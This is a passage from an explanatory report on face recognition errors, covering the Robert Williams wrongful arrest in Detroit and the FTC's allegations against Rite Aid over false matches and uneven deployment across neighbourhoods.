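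Williams's case shows how a weak lead can come to look like strong evidence. The search compared a poor still from a security video with driving licence photographs. Detectives then showed six pictures, including his, to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and the contractor picked him. The software had already searched a huge collection for a face resembling the one in the video, so anyone who compared the six pictures with that video was likely to choose the same man. The contractor's choice therefore did not independently confirm the match. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

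The software's error is distinct from the officers' failure in such cases. A search that returns a list of candidates will nearly always include innocent people, so police should arrest someone on the list only if other evidence supports it. A more accurate algorithm would have produced fewer wrong candidates, but checking Williams's whereabouts would have protected him regardless of the algorithm's accuracy.

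Eight cases can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more often per search to Black people, because police don't always disclose that they used the technology and the total number of searches is unknown. Most of the known victims are Black, which could be due to higher false match rates, the number of Black people in arrest databases, or the crimes that police choose to investigate with face recognition. The cases do show that having a human make the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person starts by assuming the match is right.

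### Rite Aid

False matches in shops can cause similar harm even when no one is arrested. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. NIST's slides use the alleged false matches as an example of false positives in operation.

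The FTC alleged that Rite Aid filled its database with poor pictures from security cameras and phones, did not test the software before using it, and did not track its false matches. The FTC also found that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones. It could not attribute this difference to a particular training set, and the quality of the pictures may have contributed.

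Other failures would have caused unequal harm whatever software Rite Aid used. White people were the largest group in the areas where about 80% of its stores were located, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where White people were not the largest group. Customers in those areas were more exposed to the system's errors. Some errors were obvious without a technical test. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle.

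Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a limited pilot it had ended more than three years earlier. It accepted a settlement that banned it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.
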